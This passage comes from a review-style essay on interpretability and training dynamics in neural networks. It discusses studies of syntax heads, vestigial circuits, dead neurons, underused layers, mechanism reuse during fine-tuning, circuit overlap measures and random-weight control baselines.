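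The grid helps identify missing evidence, but a result's position in it does not determine its strength. The pruning experiment is causal but concerns the wrong model. The suppression experiment is in the most demanding category, but it used only three seeds, and its value depends on what other effects the penalty had.

### What else the penalty changes

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might have affected some related factor, such as a closely related structure, that is the real cause. They reply that the penalty targets grammatical links specifically, and that the jump in grammatical ability followed the heads even when they changed when the heads formed. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the two merely happen to develop at similar times, but a weaker one to the possibility of a factor that always changes along with the heads.

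One such factor is attention to nearby words, since grammatically linked words are often close together. The suppressed networks attended less to the nearest words, so their lower BLiMP scores might come partly from poorer use of local context in general. A fair control would penalize attention between equally close words with no grammatical link. If that lowered the scores just as much, grammar would not explain the drop.

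Aoyama and Wilcox applied a similar penalty to small two-layer GPT-2-style models. The stronger penalty lowered BLiMP scores more than the weaker one, which supports Chen and colleagues' finding in a different kind of language model. But the penalty also had an unintended effect, changing how well the models matched human reading times, usually for the better. Aoyama and Wilcox add that it may also have done less than intended, failing to prevent some of what normally accompanies the emergence of the heads, such as more memorization.

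They also silenced individual heads at several checkpoints and found no reliable relationship between how specialized a head was and how much silencing it changed the match to human readers. Suppressing specialized heads during training suggested that these heads do have something to do with the match, though someone with only the silencing result might have concluded the opposite.

### Missing checkpoints

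Saphra still held this general position in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She says most interpretability researchers study how a model works, while she studies why it works that way. Her example is image classifiers with neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Preventing these neurons from forming during training improves performance, even though they look essential.

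She also describes the main practical obstacle. Companies that give researchers some access to a model's internals rarely release checkpoints, and multiple training runs of a large model are rarer still. Timkey and Linzen suggest that GPT-2's subject heads may have mattered more earlier in training, but could not check because GPT-2 has no public checkpoints. Aoyama and Wilcox relied on the Pythia models because they knew of no other suitable family with early enough checkpoints. Only five of the 25 BERT models that Chen and colleagues compared have checkpoints, and those checkpoints are too far apart to show the sudden rise.

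Retraining a network to suppress one structure is practical for BERT but would take a great deal of compute for a large current model. With saved checkpoints, researchers can do some of this work without retraining. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a period in training when a language model does worse than chance at choosing between two names, one of which the text has repeated. When the model does worst, the heads that promote the repeated name already hurt performance, while the mechanism that later suppresses that name is still weak. One test copies weights from a later checkpoint into an earlier one to see whether a computation the model has not yet learned would already help it.

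## Structures left over from earlier training, and units that do nothing

A part of a trained network that appears to do nothing may have lost its use during training, may never have had one, or may be active only on inputs unlike the training data. Ablating it on familiar data leaves the loss unchanged in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the part's behavior at earlier checkpoints, on unfamiliar inputs or after further training.

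### A heuristic that decides only unfamiliar cases

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules each fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which are true under the counting rule but false under the nesting rule.

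All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they disagreed about unfamiliar ones. Some counted parentheses, others came close to the nesting rule, and 18 called a string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. On familiar strings, this last heuristic would be right about every true example but only half of the false ones, or 75% overall, so the 18 models cannot have relied on it alone there.

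All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60% of the models with that setup, whereas every one-layer model with weight decay followed the counting rule. Many one-layer models that ended up counting had first gone through a stage in which their accuracy on unfamiliar strings matched the heuristic's. Li and colleagues examined checkpoints saved during this stage and found that nearly all classified strings by their first symbol.

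Li and colleagues hypothesize that a vestigial circuit explains these observations. On this account, a model learns the first-symbol heuristic early and later learns to count. It then suppresses the heuristic on familiar data, but the old circuit still determines its output on unfamiliar data. Weight decay removes the circuit because nothing in the training data keeps its weights from shrinking. But the study did not locate the circuit or show that the early heuristic and the later behaviour come from the same weights.

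A simpler account fits the same results. Suppose a model calls a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. It gets every familiar string right, because every true one starts with an opening parenthesis. The unfamiliar strings all have equal counts, so only the first symbol affects its answer to them. This model applies the same rule to all strings, without suppressing a heuristic on the familiar ones. Checking the first symbol might also lower the loss slightly, by making the model more confident about false strings that start with a closing parenthesis. If a model instead suppresses the heuristic on familiar strings, its confidence on those strings should not depend on the first symbol.

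How weight decay got rid of the heuristic is also unclear. The learning rate was 0.0001 and the weaker of the two decay settings was 0.001. If the decay worked as in AdamW, each step shrank the weights by one part in ten million. Training used a million examples, so even with one step per example the total shrinkage would have been about 10%, which seems too little to erase a circuit. A penalty that passes through Adam's rescaling could shrink unused weights much faster. Turning on weight decay only after the heuristic had formed would show whether decay removes it or steers training away from keeping it.

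Li and colleagues used weight decay to argue that some attention heads in deeper models are not vestigial. These "sign-matching" heads track which positions in a string break the nesting rule. Models with these heads usually followed the rule, but overriding the heads' attention made the models follow it more closely. Weight decay made the heads more common, which would be surprising if they were left over from earlier training. Li and colleagues conjecture that the heads are spandrels of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The argument from weight decay is suggestive, but decay also made two-layer models more likely to learn the nesting rule, which alone would make heads that accompany the rule more common.

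### Traces of a forgotten language

People adopted from abroad as small children often forget their first language, but can later relearn its sounds faster than others learn them. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in speech recognition networks by training them on one language and then abruptly switching to another.

After training switched from German to French, the network's encoder, which processes the sound, soon became useless for German. When the researchers connected it to the original German decoder, the two predicted 25.9% of word pieces correctly, compared with 25.4% when the audio was shuffled. The network ended up as good at French as one trained only on French (93.6% and 93.7%).

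The network kept traces of German that tests of these skills alone would miss. When it trained on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only network. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a network that had switched from English to French, so most of the advantage came from the earlier German training in particular. The encoder's resemblance to a German-only network survived mainly in the first four of its 12 layers. Swapping these layers with those of the French-only network reduced the advantage more than swapping later ones. Plantinga and colleagues left out the usual late reduction in the learning rate, so the traces did not survive just because learning had slowed.

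The early layers also processed French, but the way they did so was left over from German. If several versions of these layers work equally well for French, reducing the loss does not require erasing the differences that came from German. Plantinga and colleagues propose that training also tends not to change low-level features, because everything above them depends on them. Both explanations are consistent with finding the traces in the early layers. The benefit for relearning German cannot explain why the traces lasted, because the network received no German while it was learning French.

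### When an early structure is a support

Later structures may need an early structure in order to form, or the finished network may still depend on it. Researchers can test the first possibility by preventing the early structure from forming, or by removing it at an early checkpoint and continuing training. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they suppressed BERT's syntax heads. Researchers can test the second possibility by removing the structure at the end of training.

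Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, looked for early supports in two Pythia language models. They trained sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints and matched features across checkpoints by the tokens that activated them. Only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one persisted through most of training. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 were already present at step 1,000 of 143,000, when the model still predicted text badly. About a third were weakly active even before training, so training partly strengthened patterns that the random starting weights already contained.

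By the end, these persistent features "organized" 64% of all active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one. A later feature counts as organized if the tokens that activate it largely overlap with those that activate a persistent feature, either directly or through a chain of such overlaps. But a broad feature for the start of a sentence would overlap with narrower sentence-start features whether or not it had helped them form. Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

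Their ablations test whether the finished models depend on these features. The table shows how much the loss rose when the researchers removed about 50 features at once.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad features that did not persist | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Removing features one at a time did not reveal these differences, because removing a broad feature had about the same effect as removing a narrow one. The evidence that persistence itself matters is weaker for the smaller model than for the larger one, because the uncertainty ranges of the first two rows overlap in the smaller model.

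Persistent features also differed greatly in their effect on the loss. In the smaller model, removing the 32 with a clear interpretation raised the loss by only 0.001. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised it by 0.91, though with a very wide margin of error. A feature can therefore form early, last until the end of training and have a sensible meaning, yet have little effect on the loss. The 32 may still not be leftovers, because other features might compensate for their removal.

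Later training evidently changed what the persistent features contributed to the output, although much the same tokens still activated them. When Stecher and colleagues restored the output directions these features had at step 1,000, the smaller model's loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they deleted the features. They did not delete the features at step 1,000 and resume training, so it is unknown whether later features depended on them.

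### Dead neurons

A neuron can also stop responding. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted such neurons in OPT, a family of language models from 2022. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never activated across a varied sample of more than 20 million tokens. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

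"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" suggests that early layers handle simple features, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to give many of these features their own. This could explain why the model can spare some neurons, but not why the spare ones die instead of helping to represent the same features. One OPT model had no dead neurons, and it was the only one that normalized the residual stream after each block instead of before it, so the architecture may matter too.

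Some of these neurons may not be dead. A neuron that activates once in ten million tokens has about a one in seven chance of never activating in a sample of 20 million. OPT was trained on about 180 billion tokens, so this neuron would have activated roughly 18,000 times during training. Deleting it would hardly change the average loss, even if it helped a great deal each time it activated.

OPT's neurons use ReLU, so a dead one gets no gradient and can recover only if earlier layers change its input. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and suggests this is because they use SiLU, a smoother function. Penalizing activity makes more neurons inactive. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), the recommended penalty left more than 30% of neurons inactive over about a million tokens,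 and stronger penalties left even more. Inactivity directly lowers the penalty, so the objective explains at least part of this result.

The optimizer can also cause neurons to die. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, studied Muon, which adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that all its independent directions have equal strength. If a layer has more neurons than inputs, some neurons can still get much smaller updates than others. A neuron with a weak gradient then gets a small update and contributes little to the output, so its gradient stays weak. If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, the adjustment gives every neuron an update of the same size.

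When Dewulf and colleagues evened out the updates, the dead neurons disappeared in all their experiments and the models reached a lower loss. This is strong evidence that the neurons had died because of the optimizer and not because the model had no use for them. They also found dead neurons in two released models trained with Muon, though they call this check preliminary. In Rnj-1, about 1% of neurons were dead, mostly in early layers, and 99.8% of these were dead on web text, code and mathematics alike. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. Its later layers are made up of small groups, each with fewer neurons than inputs, and had no dead neurons, as the explanation predicts.

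A changing task can also leave neurons inactive. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that inactive neurons accumulate in networks that learn to play video games. These networks learn partly from their own estimates of future rewards, so their targets keep changing. To test whether this was the cause, the researchers trained an image classifier with fixed labels, and the number of inactive neurons fell during training. When they repeatedly shuffled the labels, it jumped at each shuffle. Some of these neurons may have been useful for the old labels, which would make them leftovers, but the researchers did not trace what the neurons had done before.

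Removing the inactive neurons did not affect the game-playing networks' scores. But the scores improved when Sokar and colleagues periodically gave such neurons new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. If a neuron is never active, this reset, like removal, leaves the network's output unchanged at first. The inactive neurons were useless, but the network could have used their capacity.

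### Layers that a model can spare

Researchers can often skip whole layers of a language model with little effect on its performance. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, 2026) trained models of different depths and replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

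| Layers | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 13.47 |

Fourteen layers of the deepest model did not meet this standard, though that model made the best predictions. Some of those layers may perform useful computations that a linear function can approximate.

The usual explanation is normalization. In most current models, each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of what follows. Suppose each layer's output hₗ has length 1 and the outputs point in independent random directions. The squared length of their sum after L layers is then, on average,

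E|h₁ + … + h_L|² = L

so the stream's length grows as √L. After four layers it is about 2, and the next output is half as long as the stream. After 100 layers it is about 10, and the next output is only a tenth as long. A late layer therefore changes the stream very little unless it learns to produce much larger outputs. On this account, late layers are weak as a byproduct of the way the architecture adds up their outputs.

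Muhtar and colleagues report that stronger weight decay went with less growth in the stream and better use of the layers. Here weight decay seems to help more of the network become useful, which is a different role from removing unused structure.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested the normalization account directly in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* and found less support for it. They tried a published fix that limits the growth of the stream by scaling down the normalized input more in later layers, but it did not increase the use of late layers in their models with 1.7 billion parameters. They had more success with models that started shallow and grew during training as the researchers inserted copies of the middle layers. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

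The grown models had almost the same loss as the ordinary one (1.96 or 1.97, compared with 1.96) and solved more math word problems. They also had the same final architecture, so neither normalization nor a lower loss can fully explain why the ordinary model made so little use of its last layers. Part of the explanation must be how each model was trained.

Researchers also disagree about which layers can be removed from a model with little damage. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), the first few layers were critical, but among the rest, removing a later layer did more damage than removing an earlier one. This was true of both an ordinary model and one with normalization arranged differently. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the damage, since a layer that adds little to one prediction task can matter more for general text.

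### What a harmless ablation can miss

Removing a layer may also raise the loss only slightly because many other layers do nearly the same job. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. If so, removing one of 32 such layers would raise this part of the loss by only about 3%. Each layer would therefore look dispensable on its own, even though removing 16 would double this part of the loss.

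The choice of test data can also hide an effect. Li and colleagues forced every head in their parenthesis models to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but many models changed their answers to unfamiliar strings substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere.

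## Reuse of existing mechanisms in fine-tuning and across tasks

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict ordinary text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on narrower data, such as conversations or arithmetic. Each stage has its own loss. Suppose an attention head formed during pretraining and now helps a fine-tuned model do arithmetic. The arithmetic loss can explain why the head remains, or why it has become more accurate, but not why it formed.

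A reused attention head often does the same job as before on different inputs. This is continued use, and explaining it only requires identifying the right loss. In what Gould and Vrba call exaptation, the job changes. Researchers tend to call both "reuse" or "repurposing".

### Keeping track of boxes

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found a clear case of fine-tuned models continuing to use an existing mechanism. They gave the language model Llama-7B short texts that place seven objects in seven labelled boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one of the boxes contained. To find the attention heads responsible for the answer, they copied activations from a run on a different text into the original run, one path at a time, and looked for replacements that made the right answer less likely.

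This left 72 heads in four groups. One group seems to gather information around the first mention of the box. Two more groups pass along the object's position in the text, and the last attends to that position and retrieves the object. Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the outputs of all the other heads with their averages.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
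|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, training a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, training all the weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, which included most of the original 72 and did the same jobs. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from these models into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the two arithmetic models.

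Fine-tuning therefore strengthened and enlarged a mechanism that pretraining had built, without changing what it did. But the improvement on boxes cannot itself have lowered the fine-tuning loss, because Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic expressions, which contain no boxes. Perhaps arithmetic also requires fetching items by position, and the improvement on boxes was a byproduct. Testing whether the 72 heads take part in arithmetic would help settle this.

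Other circuits change more during fine-tuning. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) compared the 300 most important connections in circuits behind "us versus them" bias before and after fine-tuning meant to reduce that bias. In GPT-2 Small, 98% of the connections remained in the top 300. In a Llama-3 model, one circuit kept 84% of its connections and another kept none.

The GPT-2 result also suggests that fine-tuning can reduce a bias while leaving the list of connections almost unchanged, so overlap can be a misleading measure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared about 65% of the top connections in another kind of circuit. Because shared connections don't necessarily do the same thing, the study also tested whether a circuit found in one version works in the other.

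### Counting the wrong letter

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small transformer to count letters in strings, so they knew its training history. When the letter to count was a, b or c, it was almost always a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. A model can solve this task by counting the a's and adding one.

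That seems to be roughly what happened. The fine-tuned model did well on strings with this pattern and badly on strings without it. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an intact ability a "wrapper".

In another version, they wrote the program for counting a's directly into a transformer's weights. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate to count b's, the model still attended to the a's. Training did not produce that mechanism, so loss reduction cannot explain its origin, although reduction of the fine-tuning loss explains its new use.

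These are good artificial examples of exaptation because a mechanism for counting one letter is now used to give answers about another. They suggest that, to support a claim of exaptation in a natural case, researchers would need to identify what the mechanism did before and show that the same parts now contribute to the new task. They would also need inputs on which the old and new tasks require different answers, because otherwise the mechanism might still be doing the old task. For example, given a string with three a's and three b's, a model that counts b's outputs three, while one that counts a's and adds one outputs four.

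Jain and colleagues also studied whether fine-tuning removes abilities. They trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. After one kind of fine-tuning, 12% of a model's stories still had a twist, the same as for a control model pretrained on stories without twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists.

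| Training steps | Twists, model that had unlearned them | Twists, control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The first model had evidently kept something that helped it relearn, as the speech networks did after switching from German to French. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are close to multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only about 16 stories. The training loss is stronger evidence, because it fell quickly for the models that had unlearned twists and never got as low for the control.

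The speed of learning is an imperfect test of reuse, and slow learning is poor evidence that a network isn't reusing an existing mechanism. Sager and colleagues took networks that could add modulo 31 and retrained them to subtract. Networks that learned subtraction from scratch needed 1,410 epochs, or passes through the data. Retrained networks needed only 640 if their addition circuit used relatively few neurons, but 1,540 if their circuit was the most spread out. An existing mechanism can evidently slow down learning a related task, perhaps because training has to change more of the mechanism when it is spread out.

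### A direction that triggers backtracking

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best candidate for exaptation in a full-sized language model. It examines a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions from a larger model. Like the larger model, it often backtracks with a "Wait".

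Ward and colleagues collected activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each of these moments, averaged them, and subtracted the average activation over the whole text. This gave a direction they could add to a model's activations while it was writing. They calculated one direction from the reasoning model and another from the original Llama model as it read the same text. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean they were identical.

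Adding the direction from the original model made the reasoning model backtrack much more often. Neither this direction nor the one from the reasoning model made the original model backtrack. Directions from other kinds of reasoning steps had much less effect, although random noise also produced some extra "Waits". The direction did not simply raise the probability of the word "Wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract.

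This shows that fine-tuning gave an existing direction a new effect, but Ward and colleagues did not establish what the direction did before. If it represented doubt about the previous step, the reasoning model may still use it that way and have learned a new response to it. The change of function would then be in the parts of the model that read the direction. If the original model did not use the direction, it was a byproduct that later became useful. Removing the direction from the original model and measuring how its predictions change would help distinguish these possibilities.

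The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It was active across much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and describe their result mainly as proof that such directions exist.

It is also unclear what the direction is now useful for. Fine-tuning rewarded the model for imitating its teacher, so writing "Wait" where the teacher wrote it lowered the loss whether or not it helped solve the problem. The models in *Backtracking is Decorative* answered just as well when they backtracked less. A repurposed direction may therefore have lowered the fine-tuning loss while contributing little to the model's reasoning.

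### Learning when to use a skill

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the broader claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. If so, the original model should do nearly as well as the fine-tuned one once something else determines when to use those skills.

They built a hybrid model to test this:

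1. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
2. For each category, they trained a direction that pushes the original model towards the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagree.
3. They let the original model write a solution while the reasoning model followed along. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the researchers added the direction for that category to the original model.

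The hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the original and reasoning models, on average, for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. It closed only 11% of the gap for four models trained by distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a teacher. The table shows three pairs on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Original model | Further training | Original | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
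|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because both use the same starting model. The last row shows the pair that Ward and colleagues studied. Distillation may have given an existing direction a new effect in the distilled model, but existing skills seem to account for almost none of that model's improvement on these problems.

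Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. Random directions made the original model worse, and choosing the category at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to 20–28%. The hybrid also changed only 5–12% of the tokens for these models, so it is very unlikely that a few directions supplied the answers.

But much of the skill may be in the timing. Knowing when to check a result can require noticing that something has gone wrong, and the hybrid relies on the reasoning model for this at every step. The experiment also doesn't prove that distillation creates new mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to find directions that activate the original model's existing ones.

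If this account of reinforcement learning is right, most of its effects are closer to continued use than to exaptation. For example, a mechanism for checking results would keep that function but run at better moments. Pretraining would explain why the mechanism exists, and the later reward would explain when it runs.

### One circuit for names and colours

A model can also use the same parts for different tasks without any fine-tuning. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the text mentions Matthew and Robert and then says that Robert gave someone a ring, and the model should predict the recipient, "Matthew". In the other, the text describes three coloured objects, and the model should predict the colour of one of them.

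In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and "mover" heads later copy the answer from the text. The main difference is in the intermediate heads. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, other heads direct them to the object the question is about. The two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, or 78%.

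Merullo and colleagues used the name circuit to predict how to correct errors in the colour task, where the model was right only 49.6% of the time. They forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because identifying the wrong colours required knowing the right answer. Redirecting the three inhibition heads alone was more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

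This is decent evidence for a shared mechanism, but not for a change of function. GPT-2 was trained on all kinds of text, and choosing which of several earlier words to copy probably lowered the loss in many contexts. The heads may have done this general job from the start. To argue that the heads formed for names and were later used for colours, researchers would need checkpoints at which the heads helped only with names.

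Another way to test whether two tasks share a mechanism is to change a model's behavior on one and see whether its behavior on the other changes too. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small transformers to copy either the first or the last item in a sequence. Depending on the balance of tasks during pretraining, the model used one part of its second layer for both tasks or relied more on a different part for each. When fine-tuned to refuse only one task, models with less separate circuits tended to refuse both, apparently as a byproduct of the sharing.

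### Whether overlap means a shared mechanism

Interpreting a figure like 78% requires knowing how much two circuits would overlap anyway. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that even circuits for different versions of a single task shared on average only 30% to 66% of the connections that appeared in either. In one case, a circuit for linking objects to their properties recovered 39% of a model's performance on a different style of prompt, while a circuit found on that style recovered 93%.

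Circuits for unrelated tasks, meanwhile, can overlap a great deal. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, in five language models. For each example, they ranked the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that made this list in at least half of its examples. They then measured three things:

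- Reuse is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. It measures consistency across examples of one task, not sharing between tasks.
- Necessity compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random control set. The control contains the same numbers of heads and feed-forward blocks, drawn from outside the circuit.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

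A circuit's necessity is the accuracy with the control set removed minus the accuracy with the circuit removed, all divided by the model's normal accuracy. If a model normally scores 90%, but 60% without the control set and 15% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 15)/90 = 0.5. If removing the other tasks' circuits also reduces accuracy to 15% on average, the specificity gap is zero, which means that the circuit matters to this task, but no more than the other tasks' circuits do.

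The results were close to the second situation. Under one method of ranking parts, median reuse was 89% and the circuits for most tasks were clearly necessary, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points. A second ranking method gave a gap of 5.4 points. When Li and Subramani ranked individual neurons instead, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, but reuse fell to about 4%, so different examples of a task mostly relied on different neurons.

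Random controls cannot reveal this lack of specificity, because parts that every task needs will usually be in the circuit and not in the control. A fair control can also be impossible to build. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits often included 20 or more of the model's 26 feed-forward blocks, which leaves too few outside the circuit to build a control with the same composition. Any two circuits of that size must overlap heavily.

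In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. The model may need a sink for both addition and science questions even if it solves them by entirely different methods. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes a similar problem with yes-or-no tasks, whose circuits may share only the components that produce the answer.

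Li and Subramani apply this criticism to Merullo and colleagues, whose shared heads might be ones that every task needs. The criticism has some merit, but Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so general-purpose feed-forward blocks cannot have inflated their figure. Merullo and colleagues also point out that the circuit for comparing numbers has almost nothing in common with the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. Their experiment with the inhibition heads tested what the shared parts do, which no measure of overlap can establish. Prakash and colleagues used random sets of heads as a control, which is weaker than using a circuit for an unrelated task, but they too identified what most of the heads in their circuit do.

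How much circuits overlap also depends on how researchers find them. Li and Subramani's two ranking methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the circuits that one of the methods produced for two different tasks shared 56%.

They also tracked reuse through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints, this time counting only parts that were important in at least 95% of a task's examples. Reuse was 44% to 67% during the first 32 billion tokens, depending on the task. It then fell to between 0% and 26% for most of the remaining training, which covered about 4 trillion tokens. This fall does not show that the model replaced shared mechanisms with specialized ones, because the measurement concerns examples of a single task. The model was also close to guessing on most of the tasks for much of pretraining, so the early consistency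 may come from parts that process any text, before the model had a mechanism for the task. Measuring the specificity gap at each checkpoint, once the model can do the tasks, would better test whether its circuits become more specialized.

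## Controls and ablations that test for a function

Researchers can test whether a component has a function by comparing it with a control, removing it, or retraining the network without the supposed benefit, but each test can give misleading results.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a pattern that an analysis finds in both random and trained networks is not by itself evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature by having a language model describe it from the text that activated it most, then use the description to identify which further examples had the right words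 highlighted.

In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. The scores dropped to roughly chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred. This suggests that the easily described features come from words having fixed embeddings. If "trainers" always has the same embedding, even a random network will treat its occurrences somewhat alike, and an autoencoder can find a feature for that word.

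One difference was that features in the trained models' later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random copies mostly still responded to only one or a few. So autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but a high average score is poor evidence that they have.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept those parts at or near their random starting values and trained the rest on Gemma 2 2B. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. When the researchers used features to edit facts, the baselines scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72.

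However, the strongest baseline was only partly random. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which leaves a component of up to 0.6 free to point anywhere. That is a lot of room for learning, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. In another type of autoencoder, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

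Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn comparisons with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to emotion, because it did not correct for how many places it had searched. In the proposed test, researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomized copies. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

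p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from 100 randomized copies at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those trained on BERT's middle layers did better than those trained on the copies.

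The right parts to randomize depend on the question. To test what a model's layers add to its embeddings, a control should keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the embeddings of place names already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and a probe on the final trained layers explained significantly more than 38%.

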